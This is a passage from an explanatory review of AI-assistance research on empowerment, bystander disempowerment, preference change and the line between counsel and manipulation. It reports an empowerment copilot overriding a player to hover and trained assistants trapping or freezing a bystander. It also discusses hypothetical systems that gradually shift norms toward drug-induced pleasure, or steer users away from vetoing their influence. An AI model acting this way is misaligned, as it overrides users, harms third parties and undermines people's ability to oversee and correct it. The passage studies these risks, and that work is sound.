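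Players landed more often with the empowerment copilot, but it is less clear that they had more control. They rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but gave them less sideways control. When the researchers weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because hovering keeps many positions within reach, even though the player wanted to land.

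Myers and colleagues made the approach work in more complicated settings, including Overcooked, a cooking game for two. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant and its partner scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 when the assistant acted at random and 5.1 with the method of Du and colleagues. The assistant also learned to follow its partner's lead. When the partner put an onion in an empty pot, the assistant added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. The partner was a program that imitated human players, so this experiment is weak evidence of how people would react.

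They also prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment over a long period guarantees the person a minimum average reward. One assumption is that her possible goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. The guarantee is therefore an average over many imaginable people, and a particular person may want something that leaves her with fewer options.

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can no longer travel as freely. They do not want an assistant to obstruct that decision, but an assistant that only maximized empowerment might. A self-binding directive also reduces a person's later options. A consent constraint respects both choices because it lets people agree to have fewer options.

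### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's control may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids. The bystander had her own goals, which played no part in the assistant's training. The paper counted her as disempowered if her effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

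They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind in two ways, rewarding the assistant either for increasing the user's empowerment or for inferring the user's goal and helping with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
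|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the session. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not have helped the user.

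The 96 percent comes from an assistant that froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant trained on empowerment already accounted for a bystander moving at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

Their definition counts a loss of any size, so the lower rates may include many trivial losses. The grids were only five squares wide, and the bystander never changed her behaviour in response to the assistant. But the results show that an assistant can take control away from someone without any incentive to harm her. Requiring only the user's consent would not have prevented this, because the assistant would not have needed the bystander's consent.

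One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached her goals. Somebody must therefore decide how much weight to give each person's control, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer.

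### Conditions on how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, addresses a system's influence on what people want, which empowerment does not account for. They argue that this influence is unavoidable, so designers should govern how the system exerts it. In their model, a person's preferences have several layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values. The system may pursue her wellbeing only through policies that meet five conditions.

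| Condition | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a limit | Compare the actions each layer would favour |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened | Left open |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences shift only so far, at each step and in total | Compare them with her expected preferences under a baseline system |
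| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow | Compare her beliefs with the evidence, for example by scoring her forecasts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it preserves her options | Extend empowerment to her beliefs and preferences, with no formula given |

For example, a man who takes on extra work to support his family may end up hardly seeing them. His practical goal then conflicts with the commitment it was supposed to serve. If *D*ₜ is the amount of conflict between his layers at time *t*, the first condition requires

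Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ ≤ ε,

where γ can give less weight to distant conflict and ε is the limit. A system that kept encouraging him to work longer would eventually exceed it.

The conditions are stronger together than separately. Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as scoring by the final self, because Bob would approve of his own conversion to conspiracy theories. Epistemic integrity would still protect him, because his new beliefs are false. It would not protect someone whom a system had persuaded to care less about her friends, because that change involves no factual error. Only the limit on influence clearly applies to her, and it depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

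Nobody has tested the framework, which Kanwal and Tran call a sketch. They do not settle how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, and a system would have to infer a person's preferences and beliefs from what she says and does. They also call the five conditions "meta-preferences", although the designer imposes them whether or not a user has expressed them. A system could meet all five without asking anyone's permission, so the conditions could supplement a consent constraint but not replace it.

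### Byrnes's doubt about counsel and manipulation

These proposals all need a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, but there may be no principled way to do so. Steven Byrnes tentatively concludes this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), after looking for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI system.

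Byrnes works on the safety of possible future systems with motives loosely modelled on human ones. Suppose such a system wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. The desire for people to feel pleasure might, on its own, lead the system to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Its respect for norms should prevent this, but he fears that the system would gradually change the norms until they allowed something similar. A reliable ban on manipulation would stop it from changing the norms in this way.

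He thinks the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If a man presses a button because someone lied about what it does, people trace the act to the liar's will and say the man was manipulated. If he presses it for his own reasons, they trace it to his will and stop there, even though his wishes also have causes, such as his biology and surroundings. A system that could predict those causes in detail would have no natural place to stop tracing them, and would treat both advice and brainwashing as events that change what people do.

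Byrnes adds that whether people call influence "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it. People who become skilled at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. An AI system with an aversion to "manipulation" might likewise classify whatever it was doing as helpful advice.

One commenter on the post objects that deception can be defined without a theory of free will. The commenter counts it as deception whenever one party communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead another to act on mistaken beliefs. This is a good definition, but the difficult cases for consent involve influence by statements that are true and complete.

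### Three attempts to draw the line

Byrnes considers several substitutes for the everyday idea. One is to compare what a person wants with what they would want if the system did nothing. Max Harms, who works on AI systems that accept human correction, had suggested, as a stopgap, penalizing a system for any difference between the two. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what a person wants, so the penalty would discourage a system from informing people.

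Harms replies in the comments that the penalty should apply only to changes in what people want for its own sake, not to changes in their plans. A system may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then concedes that he may have overstated the objection, though he still does not know how to give the systems he studies such an abstract goal.

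The distinction lets the system give ordinary information, but it has a drawback. Harms's rule would discourage the system from telling someone how pigs live, even if she would be glad to learn this and to care more about pigs as a result. Harms agrees that this stopgap is bad. In the original proposal, he regretted that it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

Another approach is to build a system that provides information but is indifferent to what the person concludes. This fits the usual idea of an honest adviser, and it would remove the incentive in the invented example of the operation, because the system would gain nothing from a "yes". Byrnes objects that a system can't explain things well if it is indifferent to what people conclude. He wants future systems to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people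 are confused and works out how to correct them. Such a system must aim to change people's beliefs, which are entangled with their desires.

A commenter suggests a promising compromise: the system tries to make people understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to affect their conclusion. This seems right for consent, because a hospital can test whether a patient understands the risks of an operation and reward an app for her understanding, whether or not she agrees to the operation. The compromise suits Byrnes's purpose less well, because a system might have to let people dismiss a warning about a catastrophe after they have understood it. The system would also still choose which evidence to explain first.

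The remaining possibility is for a system to learn which interactions people consider good or bad and avoid the bad ones, without any definition of manipulation. Byrnes thinks this brings back his original problem, because the system can gradually shift the judgements it relies on. He specifies that people should judge an interaction before it influences them, since a brainwashed person would be happy in hindsight. But over several years, many earlier interactions may already have influenced how people judge the next one.

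One of the more hopeful commenters argues that a system that truly follows instructions could tell its user about borderline cases and let her veto them. If it likes pink ponies, for example, it would admit that it keeps presenting futures full of them favourably, and she could tell it to stop. Another commenter replies that the system could steer her away from asking, or use methods that she would not recognize as manipulation at the time but would have rejected if told beforehand. The veto protects her as long as the system follows instructions more strongly than it pursues its own preferences, but nobody in the discussion explains how to guarantee that.

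Byrnes also discusses Jacob Cannell, who argued in 2022 that empowerment is almost all that AI alignment needs. Byrnes suspected that Cannell expected a system to learn what it means not to be manipulated itself and then apply that idea to humans. Cannell replies that this is not quite his view, because although a powerful system would probably have a notion of its own empowerment, a system with only that notion would be dangerous. He agrees that people's manipulable desires complicate every approach to alignment, so he accepts what the eight rooms suggest. He goes further, saying that a system maximizing human empowerment might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential, as sometimes happens between parents and children.

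### Judging how a value changed

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* takes a more optimistic view of the dividing line. It argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is good, which avoids having to choose between the earlier and the later self as the judge of the result.

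Ammann illustrates this with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann suggests that the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system supplies many videos about it. Finley did not seek the change but was under much less pressure than Elsa, and Ammann leaves the case undecided.

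Designers can help users change course, as Kumar's call for lasting recourse also requires. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI in virtual and augmented reality, has the assistant propose an action, wait for approval and let the user reverse it. Before any clearance went out, an air traffic manager could undo the assistant's draft. This makes delegated actions reversible, but it cannot undo a change in what the manager wants.

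Byrnes's example of drifting norms is a hard test for Ammann's account. Suppose a system never lies, but makes people slightly more favourable to drug-induced pleasure each year for thirty years, until they vote for heroin drips. Each year's public would approve of that year's change, so a system that relied on current human judgement would allow it. Ammann's account gives a reason to object, because the system chose the direction and nobody set out to change in that way. The power to stop is less useful here, because people could have stopped the process in any year but wanted to less and less.

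The example is harder if people ask the system to help them rethink their attitude to pleasure and it openly argues for the drips. They started this process and can end the conversation, but whether they are still directing it depends on how the system argues. Judging that requires the distinction between counsel and manipulation, which Byrnes could not define. Ammann does not present self-determination as a complete account, and this case shows that it needs that distinction too.

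Another commenter defends a related test, based on a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Roughly, a change is legitimate if the person would already defer to the opinion she expects to hold after it. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the wish it would give them. The first generation could reject the drips under this test even if it knew its grandchildren would vote for them. But the test works only if someone forecasts the change while people still hold their earlier values, and people have little occasion to ask for a forecast when their values drift gradually.

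Byrnes replies that "legitimate" is a more helpful word than "not manipulative", but that it describes a complicated mixture of human wishes and is not a precise definition. Courts can apply equally vague standards, such as undue influence, because a judge can look at all the circumstances of one case. Vagueness is more dangerous in an AI system's objective, since training would favour any influence that raised the system's reward and that the standard failed to exclude.
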